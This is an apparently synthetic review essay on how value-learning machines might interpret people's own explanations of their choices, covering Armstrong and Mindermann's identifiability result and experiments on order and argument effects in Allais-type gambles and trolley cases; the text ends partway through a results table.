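# How order and presentation affect people's judgements of competing explanations for their own choices

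## Why would a machine ask people to explain their own choices?

People can often explain the same choice as either a preference or a mistake. A shopper who pays extra for a familiar brand may value the familiarity, or may have picked it out of habit and regret it at home. The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the choice later, and it has become a practical problem for designers of *value learners*, machines that infer what a person wants from choices, statements or answers, and then act on the result. When behaviour fits both explanations, one proposal is to show them to the person and ask which they accept. The answer may depend on which explanations the person sees, which comes first, and how they are written. Psychologists have studied such influences for decades, though mostly on other questions.

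### Three ways to move the price of chocolate

In the essay *Three anchorings*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with three chocolate sales, in each of which changing a single detail changes the price. In the random-number sale, customers look at the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and then name the price they would actually pay. People with high digits name higher prices. In the rude-seller sale, some customers meet an ordinarily polite seller and others meet a very rude one, who gets lower offers. In the taste sale, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, and the delicious batch sells for more.

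Almost everyone calls the effect of the digits a *bias*, a systematic influence on choice that does not reflect what the person wants. (Psychologists call this one anchoring.) Taste is nearly another word for preference, so almost nobody would call its effect a bias. People disagree about rudeness. The seller's manners don't change the chocolate, but many people think it fair to consider manners when dealing with someone. Offering the rude seller less is therefore an *ambiguous choice*, meaning that it fits both a preference and a bias, and we can't tell from behaviour alone which produced it.

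These are predictions about what people would pay and say; Armstrong ran no experiment. The random-number sale result is also less certain than its fame suggests, since *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that the effect occurs only when nobody has to pay. The argument needs only the contrast between the cases, which remains even if anchoring is limited to imagined purchases.

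People sort the cases very differently even though the behaviour has the same form. A companion essay, *Normative assumptions*, suggests that this is because most of what people mean by rationality is a theory of what should not matter. The time of day seems a good enough reason to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, but a random number does not seem a good enough reason to change what one pays. The essay varies the sale again by having the seller insult or compliment the customer, first in private and then while the exchange is broadcast to the world. Paying less after an insult looks more reasonable than paying less after a low number, and more reasonable still with an audience. A record of prices would look the same in every version, so the judgement that insults are relevant and digits are not must come from something other than the prices.

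### The same bids from different wants

A hypothetical auction illustrates the problem. A woman bids for a bar of chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so her best strategy is to bid what the bar is worth to her. Her preferred kind, either milk or dark, is worth €40 to her, and the other kind €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions a random number, 60 or 0, and then describes the bar as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. Hearing 60 raises her bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10.

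Suppose an observer sees her bid €50, €30, €40 and €20 in the four possible situations. The natural explanation is that she prefers milk chocolate and anchors on the number. But she might instead prefer dark chocolate and have a second bias besides anchoring, where the pleasant word "sweet" raises any bid by €10 and the unpleasant word "sour" lowers it by €10.

| Announcement | She prefers milk; the number sways her | She prefers dark; the number and the word sway her | Her bid |
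|---|---|---|---|
| 60, "sweet" | 40 + 10 | 30 + 10 + 10 | €50 |
| 0, "sweet" | 40 − 10 | 30 − 10 + 10 | €30 |
| 60, "sour" | 30 + 10 | 40 + 10 − 10 | €40 |
| 0, "sour" | 30 − 10 | 40 − 10 − 10 | €20 |

The bids match to the euro. A machine buying her a present would nevertheless choose milk on one account and dark on the other.

There are more than two possible accounts of her bids. She might get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number she has just heard, in which case the number's effect reflects a taste rather than a bias. The effect of the words could also reflect a taste, if chocolate really gives her more pleasure under a nicer description. That makes six accounts, two in which she prefers milk and four in which she prefers dark. Picking one of the six takes about 2.6 bits of information (log₂ 6), which the bids do not contain.

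An obvious remedy is to run another experiment in which she chooses the number that the auctioneer announces. If she enjoys naming nearby prices, she should ask for 0, so that she can satisfy that taste for little money. If she anchors and knows it, she should ask for a number equal to her own valuation, which would cancel the bias. Her request would be good evidence only to an observer who already assumes that she wants money, that she values a euro the same wherever it comes from, and that she can notice an anchor. An observer who drops those assumptions can always credit her with one more taste, this time for asking for numbers that match her valuation. Such a taste sounds absurd to anyone who knows what people are like, but that knowledge did not come from the bids.

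### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person using two unknowns. The first is a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants by assigning a value to every action in every situation. The second is a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. The policy π is the resulting behaviour, meaning what the person would do in each situation. The observer has to find a planner and a reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π.

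Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. A woman who drinks coffee every morning may love coffee and plan well, or hate it and plan terribly. Watching her for longer would not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation. A machine that acts on a wrong guess could incur a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards to show that whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that remains possible.

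Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring the simple ones, and a coffee-hater who plans terribly does not look simple. The surprising part of the paper is that this preference fails to help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis. They then exhibit three absurd descriptions of a person that are about as short as any description of that behaviour can be:

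- the person wants nothing and carries out π by rote;
- the person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and succeeds every time;
- the person wants only to avoid doing what π prescribes, and fails every time.

Each needs little more than π itself and a few extra lines of code. They also show that any sensible description has an opposite of nearly the same length. The opposite reverses everything the person wants and has the planner pursue the worst option instead of the best, so it produces the same behaviour.

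They argued, but did not prove, that the sensible description is actually longer than the absurd ones. They reasoned that it must contain a lot of detail about bias, such as why anchoring should be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one. Critics have replied that human behaviour is also complicated, so a complicated account of it may still be the shortest there is. They add that the same reasoning would count against physics, where one can also move content between the laws and the starting conditions without changing any prediction. The reply weakens the unproved step but does less damage to the conclusion, since the near-tie between a description and its opposite does not depend on that step. The comparison with physics also fails in an important way. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*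 points out that two theories of gravity that will always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. The choice between milk and dark chocolate, however, matters to the woman who receives the present.

Economists have long known a milder form of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to the 1990s the finding that behaviour, without further restrictions, does not determine a unique set of preferences and beliefs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists some remedies, including watching the person in additional environments. That remedy is not enough for Armstrong and Mindermann's version, because the observer does not know how rational the person is, and the same uncertainty arises in every new environment. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for people who are still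 learning to choose well. An observer who assumes only that their mistakes become negligible on average can learn their favourite action in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the rest. Stronger guarantees require a stronger assumption about how their errors depend on the stakes.

Inference can work with assumptions of that sort. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A naive learner would conclude that this person wants to smoke. They wrote a program that allows for false beliefs and temptation, and compared its inferences with those of human judges. In one test, 31 people explained why a character on a map had walked towards a vegetarian café but ended up in a doughnut shop beside it. Some wrote that the character preferred that shop to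 a nearer branch, some that the character did not know the nearer branch was open, and some that the character had given in to temptation. The program gave its highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation. In another test, the character chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three, yet 54 per cent of 50 judges inferred a preference for the café. The program put the probability of that preference at 59 per cent. The judges' figure has a margin of 7 points either way, so it is hard to distinguish from an even split. The judges in both tests were also explaining a stranger's choices, not their own, but the free-form answers in the first test show how readily people produce rival explanations for a single act.

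### Asking as a way out, and as an assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a *normative assumption*. It is a claim about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that no amount of observation could supply. People must share some of these assumptions, or they would not agree so widely about the random-number sale. *Three anchorings* treats that agreement as a reason for optimism and proposes that machines use the models people already have of themselves and each other.

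A poker hand from the appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows what such a model could add. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob, who is betting with great confidence, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing a large pot, and has concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect the calculation in her head would know which goal she had by seeing whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. Nobody can yet read a brain in that way, so asking Alice is an easier substitute.

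Asking people to explain their choices also requires an assumption, because an answer is another piece of behaviour and the theorem applies to it as well. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) compares a machine interpreting human statements to a citizen listening to a dishonest politician, whose words can be moves in a game and carry no information about what the politician believes. If a customer says "I was wrong to let the number sway me", a machine could interpret this as a sincere confession of bias or as the act of a perfectly rational person who likes to sound modest. The first interpretation assumes that what people say about their choices is evidence of what they want. Designers have to supply that assumption because it cannot be derived from the data. *Normative assumptions* observes that labelling some statements as honest and others as misleading leaves the same problem,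 because the labels are human answers too.

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin argued that people's approval can be useful even if it is biased, as long as its biases differ from those that affect their actions. For instance, people discount the future more steeply in what they do than in what they say they favour, and a machine with access to both could learn something from the difference. On this view, a customer's answer could add to what the machine learns from their choices, even if both are biased.

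Armstrong and Mindermann warned against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality, because these assessments change with a person's history and with "how the issue is being presented to them". They cited a study in which survey answers shifted with the order of the questions, and a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about the *Allais pattern*. People who show this common pattern favour certainty in one choice between gambles and the larger prize in another. Their choices break the *sure-thing principle*, the statistician Leonard Savage's rule that an outcome shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Some participants in the experiment changed their minds about which answer was rational. Armstrong later proposed ways of questioning people that disturb them as little as possible.

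### Two different questions

A machine can ask a person about their choice in two ways. It can offer an *explanation*, a claim about why the person chose as they did, and ask whether it is true. An honest person can get this wrong, because people have limited knowledge of their own reasons. Or it can offer an *argument*, a case for or against having chosen that way, and ask whether the person stands by choosing for that reason. The answer to this second question is a *verdict*, the person's judgement, after considering explanations or arguments, on whether they stand by the choice.

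A value learner needs to ask both whether something influenced an ambiguous choice and whether the person approves of that influence in order to classify the choice. The customer who offered the rude seller less may agree that the rudeness lowered her offer. The machine then has grounds to record a preference if she thinks this was right, while a bias is more likely if she wishes it had not happened. If she denies that the rudeness affected her offer, her opinion of people who punish rudeness is still evidence of her values, but it doesn't explain this offer.

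Most of the relevant experiments address the second question. They give people arguments for and against a choice and record whether they keep it. In conversation the two questions overlap, because an explanation can also serve as an argument. For example, telling someone that a random number set their price gives them a reason to change it. Evidence about arguments therefore bears indirectly on competing explanations.

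### What an order effect would look like

A machine might question 2,000 customers who all priced a box of chocolates at €6 when a polite seller was selling it, but offered a rude seller €4. It would show them two accounts of their choice. The manners account reads: "You offered less because you would rather not reward rudeness." The mood account reads: "The rudeness put you in a bad temper, which made the chocolates seem less appealing." The machine would then ask whether they stand by the lower offer. The wording would be the same for everyone, but half would read the manners account first and half the mood account first.

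Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people who read the manners account first stand by their offer, but only 450 of the 1,000 who read the mood account first do. Chance would hardly ever produce such a gap between groups this large. This gap is an *order effect*, a change in the verdict caused only by the sequence in which the same material appears. Since each account did better when it came first, the effect is one of *primacy*. If the later account had more influence, it would be *recency*.

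A *presentation effect* is a change in the verdict caused by wording, format, label or source while the content stays the same. For example, the machine might keep the order fixed but replace "a bad temper" with "an irrational flash of temper", or attribute the mood account to a psychologist. If fewer people then stood by their offers, the new wording or the attribution would have caused the change. Wording and content are not always easy to separate, since "irrational" arguably adds a claim of its own.

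Showing each order equally often, as this machine does, is called *counterbalancing*. It lets the designers measure the order effect, here 15 percentage points, or average it out and report that 52.5 per cent stand by the offer. That average describes the group, and a single query can't distinguish an *order-consistent respondent*, who gives the same verdict whichever explanation comes first, from someone whose verdict would flip. The totals don't show which customers would flip, but the invented figures imply that at least 15 per cent would, and possibly many more, since people who flip in opposite directions cancel out.

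## Do people change their minds when shown an argument against their choice?

The customers in the chocolate example were invented, but researchers have run similar exchanges with real people choosing between gambles. They show participants an argument against their choices and let them choose again. Most of the experiments concern the Allais pattern. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether it is a mistake or a reasonable preference.

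### The Allais problem and Savage's reversal

The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to make two choices. In the version from *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, the first choice is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

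Each answer seems sensible by itself. The conflict is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prizes.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain-million problem, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Certain-million problem, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Long-shot problem, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Long-shot problem, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

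Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes. Without those tickets, the two problems are identical. Both offer a choice between $1 million on all eleven remaining tickets and $5 million on ten of them with nothing on the other. Under the sure-thing principle, tickets 12 to 100 should not affect the choice, so anyone who chooses the $1 million option in one problem should also choose it in the other.

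The same conflict appears in expected utility theory, which assumes people weight the value *u* of each prize by its probability. Preferring the sure million means *u*($1m) is greater than 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.89*u*($1m) + 0.01*u*($0). Subtracting 0.89*u*($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11*u*($1m) > 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0). Preferring the risky option in the long-shot problem gives the opposite inequality, so no values of *u* fit both choices.

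Allais thought the covered column did matter, because it makes the million certain. Someone who gambles in the certain-million problem and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed million. In the long-shot problem that person would probably have won nothing anyway, so there is no guarantee to protect and the larger prize is worth trying for.

Savage broke his own principle when Allais gave him two such problems over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952, according to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020). He chose the safe option in one and the risky option in the other. He later laid the gambles out by ticket number and asked himself only what he wanted if one of the first eleven tickets came up. He decided he would rather have the smaller sum outright, so he switched to the safe option in the long-shot problem. In his 1954 book he wrote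 that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original answers.

Savage was an unusual subject because he was persuading himself with his own theory. Accepting the principle also doesn't fully explain his reversal, since the principle requires only that the two answers match, and he could have made them match by gambling in both problems. An observer who learned only that Savage regarded his pair of answers as a mistake would not know which answer to discard, or whether he was cautious or bold.

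### Slovic and Tversky's two experiments

In 1968 the decision researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon tried arguments of this kind on business executives. They made their choices, read arguments for both sides, and then discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the principles of decision theory either at the start or after the discussion. Other researchers suspected that MacCrimmon had persuaded the executives to change their minds, perhaps without meaning to.

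Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with written arguments. In their first experiment, 29 people answered a hypothetical Allais problem. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument against their answers, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument against theirs. When everyone chose again, few revised their answers, and 17 of the 29 (59 per cent) showed the Allais pattern. The sample was small, so the margin of error is about 18 points either way, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon the pattern once someone explains the principle to them.

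In the other experiment, different participants read both arguments and rated how convincing they were before making any choice. They did this for an Allais problem and for one devised by Daniel Ellsberg, which involves bets with unknown odds. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call the results puzzling. Participants rated the argument against the principle as more compelling in both problems, yet in the Allais problem most of them then chose as the principle requires.

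The experiments can't show whether people follow the principle more often when they hear the arguments early rather than late, because the experiments also differed in how many arguments each person read and in whether anyone rated them. The mismatch between ratings and choices is more informative, since it arose within a single group. A value learner would have recorded support for Allais if it used these participants' ratings of the arguments, but support for Savage if it used their next choices.

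Later experiments of this kind were no more decisive. According to the review by Benjamin and colleagues, Herbert Moskowitz found in 1974 that people playing for real stakes moved only slightly towards the principle after reading one argument on each side. In 2017 Vincent Eli taught people three rules, including the principle and a rule based on Allais's defence of breaking it. Among those who understood all three, the largest group broke the principle in the way Allais defended.

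### A larger test with real money

Economists at the University of Osnabrück in Germany repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment online with 147 people. Participants made 30 choices between pairs of lotteries, in random order. Two of these formed an Allais problem, and the economists used the other 28 to check that people behaved online much as they do in a laboratory. Participants then saw the two Allais choices again, with their own answers and an argument attributed to "some economists". The instructions said that there were no right answers and that nobody had to agree. Participants then made the two choices again. The computer paid out on one of the 32 choices, picked at random, so both the original and the repeated answers could affect earnings, which averaged €13.05.

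Participants saw the lotteries from the start as strips of numbered tickets, with tickets 26 to 100 paying the same in both options. Everyone therefore had something like Savage's layout before reading any argument, which may help explain why 87 of the 147 followed the sure-thing principle at their first attempt. It also means a new diagram can't have made people switch later.

The other 60 broke the principle in one of two ways. Some showed the Allais pattern, and a similar number showed the reverse, taking the risk where Allais would play safe and vice versa. Both groups read Savage's argument, and those who had followed the principle read Allais's. Nobody read a defence of the reverse pattern, because the economists knew of none.

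| First answers | Argument shown | Followed the principle afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 31 | 2 | 87 |
| Broke the principle | Savage's | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
| All participants | | 86 | 50 | 11 | 147 |

The number of people who followed the principle fell only from 87 to 86, but 32 people had started to follow it and 33 had stopped. These 65 people were 44 per cent of the participants. A value learner that recorded only the group total would have inferred that the arguments had no effect, while one that recorded each person's latest answer would have reclassified almost half of the participants.

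The kind of violation also changed. At first, the Allais pattern and its reverse were about equally common, as they might be if people were making careless errors. After the arguments, the Allais pattern outnumbered its reverse by 50 to 11. The economists concluded that Allais was right and that it can be reasonable to break the principle. They also judged his argument more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people moved from following the principle to the Allais pattern and 16 moved the other way (p = 0.03).

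### How much of the switching did the arguments cause?

The comparison of 31 with 16 depends on how many people could have moved in each direction. Of the 87 people who read Allais's argument, 31 (36 per cent) then switched to his pattern. Only 33 to 42 people started with the Allais pattern, since 17 kept it, 16 switched to the principle, and at most 9 moved to the reverse pattern. Savage's argument was therefore followed by a switch in 38 to 48 per cent of them, and by that measure it did at least as well as Allais's.

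The design also made Allais patterns likely to outnumber the reverse pattern. Suppose the 60 violators had been split evenly, 30 to each pattern, and each argument convinced 40 per cent of its readers. Savage's argument would have removed 12 people from each group, leaving 18 in both. Allais's argument would then have added about 35 people to only one group, making the final count 53 to 18. Two equally persuasive arguments can thus produce a large imbalance if nobody argues for the reverse pattern. The economists acknowledged that the imbalance was unsurprising if both arguments were persuasive. The imbalance is evidence that Allais's argument can persuade people, but not that it is more persuasive than Savage's.

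Some people would have changed their answers without reading an argument. The Osnabrück economists report no group that chose again without one, so an estimate of how often this happens has to come from another study. Benjamin and colleagues asked students the same questions about risky investments in two sessions, two to four weeks apart. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, 27.5 per cent of initial answers differed between sessions.

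A person switches between following the principle and breaking it when exactly one of their two answers changes. If each answer changes independently with probability *q*, the chance of a switch is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 40 per cent when *q* is 0.275. The Osnabrück switching rates were 38 per cent for people who had followed the principle and 53 per cent for people who had broken it. Random changes could therefore account for most of the switching.

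The direction of the switches is evidence against that conclusion, at least for Allais's argument. Random changes should lead people to the Allais pattern and its reverse about equally often, but 31 of his readers switched to the Allais pattern and only 2 to the reverse. If random changes added about 2 people to each side, the argument accounts for nearly all the rest. Participants in Osnabrück could also see their earlier answers while choosing again, and had minutes rather than weeks to change their minds, so they probably wavered less than the students did.

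No similar check exists for Savage's argument. Someone who answers both problems by tossing a coin will break the principle half the time, so careless people were probably more common among the violators. Many of them would have followed the principle on a second attempt just by paying attention or by luck. In other experiments, people who repeated their choices without seeing an argument also tended to become more consistent with expected utility theory. In one that Benjamin and colleagues describe, participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Their average score on an index of consistency, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761. Some of the 32 people who switched after reading Savage's argument would surely have switched without it.

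*Experimenter demand* may also explain the switching. Participants often try to work out what a researcher wants and do it, so a person who reads that economists disagree with them may switch out of politeness or embarrassment. The Osnabrück economists replied that polite people should follow any argument equally often, whereas 53 per cent followed Savage's and only 36 per cent followed Allais's. But the two arguments went to different people, and those who had answered carelessly had less reason to resist. A companion experiment at the same university gave the economists better support, because people switched about as often after reading both arguments as after reading only the opposing one.

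### Asking people to endorse a rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce the pressure by having people disagree with themselves. They showed 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, general rules for choosing between lotteries. One was *independence*, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. It requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportions with a third lottery. The Allais pattern breaks this rule too.

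Participants saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles with a written description, and decided whether to let the computer apply it for them or make the choice themselves. Their decision could affect their pay, because the computer might use the rule to pick the lottery that determined it. To test whether people would accept any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each one. The opposite of independence, for example, tells a person to reverse their preference after the mixing. They found that 83 per cent of participants accepted independence and 14 per cent accepted its opposite.

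Participants then made a series of lottery choices that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Three quarters of those who had endorsed independence broke it at least once. Endorsing a rule did not seem to help people follow it. Across the six sensible rules, people broke those they had endorsed 30 per cent of the time and those they had declined 24 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

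Whenever a lottery choice conflicted with a rule the participant had endorsed, the participant saw the two side by side. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged. In the 468 conflicts across the six rules, people changed their choices to fit the rule 47 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 13 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck took this as evidence that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards.

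Their support for independence was weaker. They also repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people, using a simpler screen.

| Rule in conflict with the person's choices | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices but still broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
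| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the online rows, people who had endorsed a rule changed their choices to fit it about as often when the rule was absurd as when it was sensible. Far fewer people endorsed the absurd rule, and those who did tended to do worse on questions testing whether they had understood the instructions, so the two rows describe somewhat different people. Even so, if people will revise a choice to fit a rule that makes no sense, then revising one to fit independence is weak evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

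Revision was not a sign of unusually careful thought either. Online participants also took a test of their ability to resist tempting but wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the rule in 30 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may rely on a rule when a choice is difficult. One participant, who switched all the choices that had broken the rule, said they had also been the most troublesome to make.

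Choices that people left unchanged are also hard to interpret. In another version of the experiment, where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last, most likely because they were tired. A value learner that treats every unchanged answer as a considered preference would include some that people were too tired to reconsider.

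### Reconsidering without an argument

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without showing them any arguments. They presented the same underlying choice in several formats. For example, a two-stage gamble might appear as a branching tree on one screen and as a list of final chances on another. Each change of format tested a simple principle, and together these principles make up most of what expected utility theory requires. Students could judge for themselves whether the format should matter, without having to follow a complicated explanation.

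When a student's answers differed between formats, the student saw both on the computer and had to say whether it made sense to choose differently or whether the choices should be the same. Students who wanted them to be the same could then say which answer better represented their preference. They could also keep both answers or swap both. For comparison, students answered the same question about some pairs of answers that already matched.

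The 237 students who came back for a second session revised inconsistent answers to match in 46.0 per cent of cases, but changed matching answers in only 1.9 per cent. Being asked to reconsider was therefore not enough to make people change. The result doesn't rule out experimenter demand, because students who wanted to look consistent would also change answers that differed and leave matching ones alone. Benjamin and colleagues regretted telling students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, because "but" hints at an error.

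Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence. Among students who saw the same sums both times, agreement between sessions was 72.5 per cent for initial answers and 77.7 per cent for reconsidered ones. This modest gain suggests that at least some students were getting closer to a stable preference. If they were only making their answers consistent within each session, they might have settled on one option in the first session and the other in the second.

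In 45.7 per cent of revisions, students said they had made a mistake, and in 38.4 per cent they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle, but a value learner might need to treat them differently, because a student who made a mistake wanted the same thing all along, while one whose wishes changed during the questioning may have been reporting a real preference at the start. When students left inconsistent answers alone, they most often said the situations differed enough to justify different choices.

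Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies that students committed fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent. Students did not improve on one principle, which requires people to make the same choice at a later stage of a gamble whether or not they gave up a safe option to get there. They violated it 13.9 per cent of the time at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. This resembles Allais's idea that a forgone certainty can matter, but only loosely, because giving up the safe option made some students bolder and about as many more cautious.

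### Why the studies disagree

People who had broken a principle reacted fairly similarly across these experiments. They moved towards it in 53 per cent of cases in Osnabrück, 46 per cent at Cornell and 34 per cent in the Ohio State test of independence. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a percentage of people and the others are percentages of conflicts, but none of them is evidence that nearly everyone accepts the principle on reflection, or that hardly anyone does.

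The experiments differed more in how they treated people who had followed the principle. In Osnabrück, these people read an argument for breaking it, and more than a third then did. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people no chance to reconsider choices that already fitted a rule they endorsed. The Cornell students could reconsider matching answers, but nobody gave them a reason to make those answers differ. In the latter two experiments, compliance could therefore rise but had little opportunity to fall. A value learner that asks people to reconsider only the choices its designers suspect of bias would create the same imbalance, and could wrongly record the result as agreement with the designers.

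The form of the challenge also matters. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for the principles than earlier researchers did because a general rule looks attractive when nobody mentions the reasons for breaking it. Someone can endorse independence as a pattern of coloured circles without thinking about how it would feel to lose a guaranteed million, a loss that Allais's argument brings to mind. But people who consider a rule in the abstract can't be swayed by the details of a single vivid example, and Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know which rules people would apply to all their choices.

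The experiments also studied different kinds of inconsistency. Few people want to choose differently because a gamble appears as a tree instead of a list, and the economists could find no defence for the reverse pattern in Osnabrück. People gave up such choices fairly readily. But many people find the reason for the Allais pattern convincing, even some who don't act on it.

Slovic and Tversky identified a problem that all of these designs share. Participants can't judge a principle they don't understand, but the more thoroughly an experimenter explains it, the more likely participants are to conclude that the experimenter wants them to accept it.

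## Does it matter which argument comes first?

The researchers who argued with people about gambles chose which argument each person read and when. Slovic and Tversky varied the timing, but changed too much else to isolate its effect. A cleaner test would give people who had all made the same choice the same two explanations for it, and randomize which one each person read first. No published experiment appears to have done this, either with explanations or with arguments for and against the choice.

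The closest experiments had people reconsider their own lottery choices, but varied the number of arguments rather than their order. Studies of moral dilemmas did vary the order, and some also asked people which general principle they accepted, but the dilemmas were imaginary. Experiments in which people hear both sides of a lawsuit or policy debate are less relevant, because participants aren't judging their own choices.

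### One argument or two

Kruse, one of the Osnabrück economists, reported the companion experiment in a 2022 doctoral thesis. People switched about as often after reading both arguments as after reading only the opposing one. A defence of one's own choice may therefore add little, since people who have just chosen a gamble presumably know what attracted them to it. But an experiment with too few people could miss a real difference. By a standard calculation, it would need about 370 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in switching from 35 to 45 per cent. An average can also hide an order effect, for example if a defence strengthens a choice when people read it first but irritates them when they read it last.

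In 1999, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used opposing arguments for a different purpose. They gave people arguments for both the standard answer to a problem and a non-standard one, let them answer again, and looked at how their answers changed. They relied on Slovic and Tversky's *understanding/acceptance principle*, the idea that people accept a correct rule more readily the better they understand it. If the principle holds, people who read both arguments should tend to move towards the correct answer, and those best able to follow the arguments should accept it most often.

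Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objected that there was little evidence that the principle could be applied successfully. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results give this objection some support, since participants who were worse at resisting tempting wrong answers changed their choices to fit independence more often. If the last argument has an advantage, people may also move towards an answer because they read its defence last, so researchers need to counterbalance the order of the arguments before using the method to draw conclusions about understanding.

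Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used people's own earlier answers in place of arguments. They adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, but left out the absurd rules and called the sensible ones "choice assistants". They also let participants revise every choice related to a rule, including choices that already fitted it, so compliance could fall as well as rise.

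With these changes, nearly 70 per cent of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify were intentional, meaning that the person kept breaking the rule and ended up declining it. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it. About half of the participants fell into a clear category, and 52 per cent of those broke at least one rule intentionally. Since the experiment changed several features at once, it can't show which of them produced the difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck's results.

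Herweg and colleagues shuffled the decisions within each stage to avoid order effects, but they always ran the stages in the same order, with the rules before the lotteries. Someone who first faced a lottery they might bitterly regret could have judged the rule differently.

### How one moral case affects the next

The best evidence on order comes from trolley problems in moral philosophy. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. In the Drop case, someone can save them by pulling a lever that drops a person onto the track. Most people judge pushing to be worse than switching.

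Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave such cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, along with dilemmas about moral luck and about the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. The order of the cases affected all three groups to a similar degree. The researchers then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), to see whether anything would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

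| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Size of the effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

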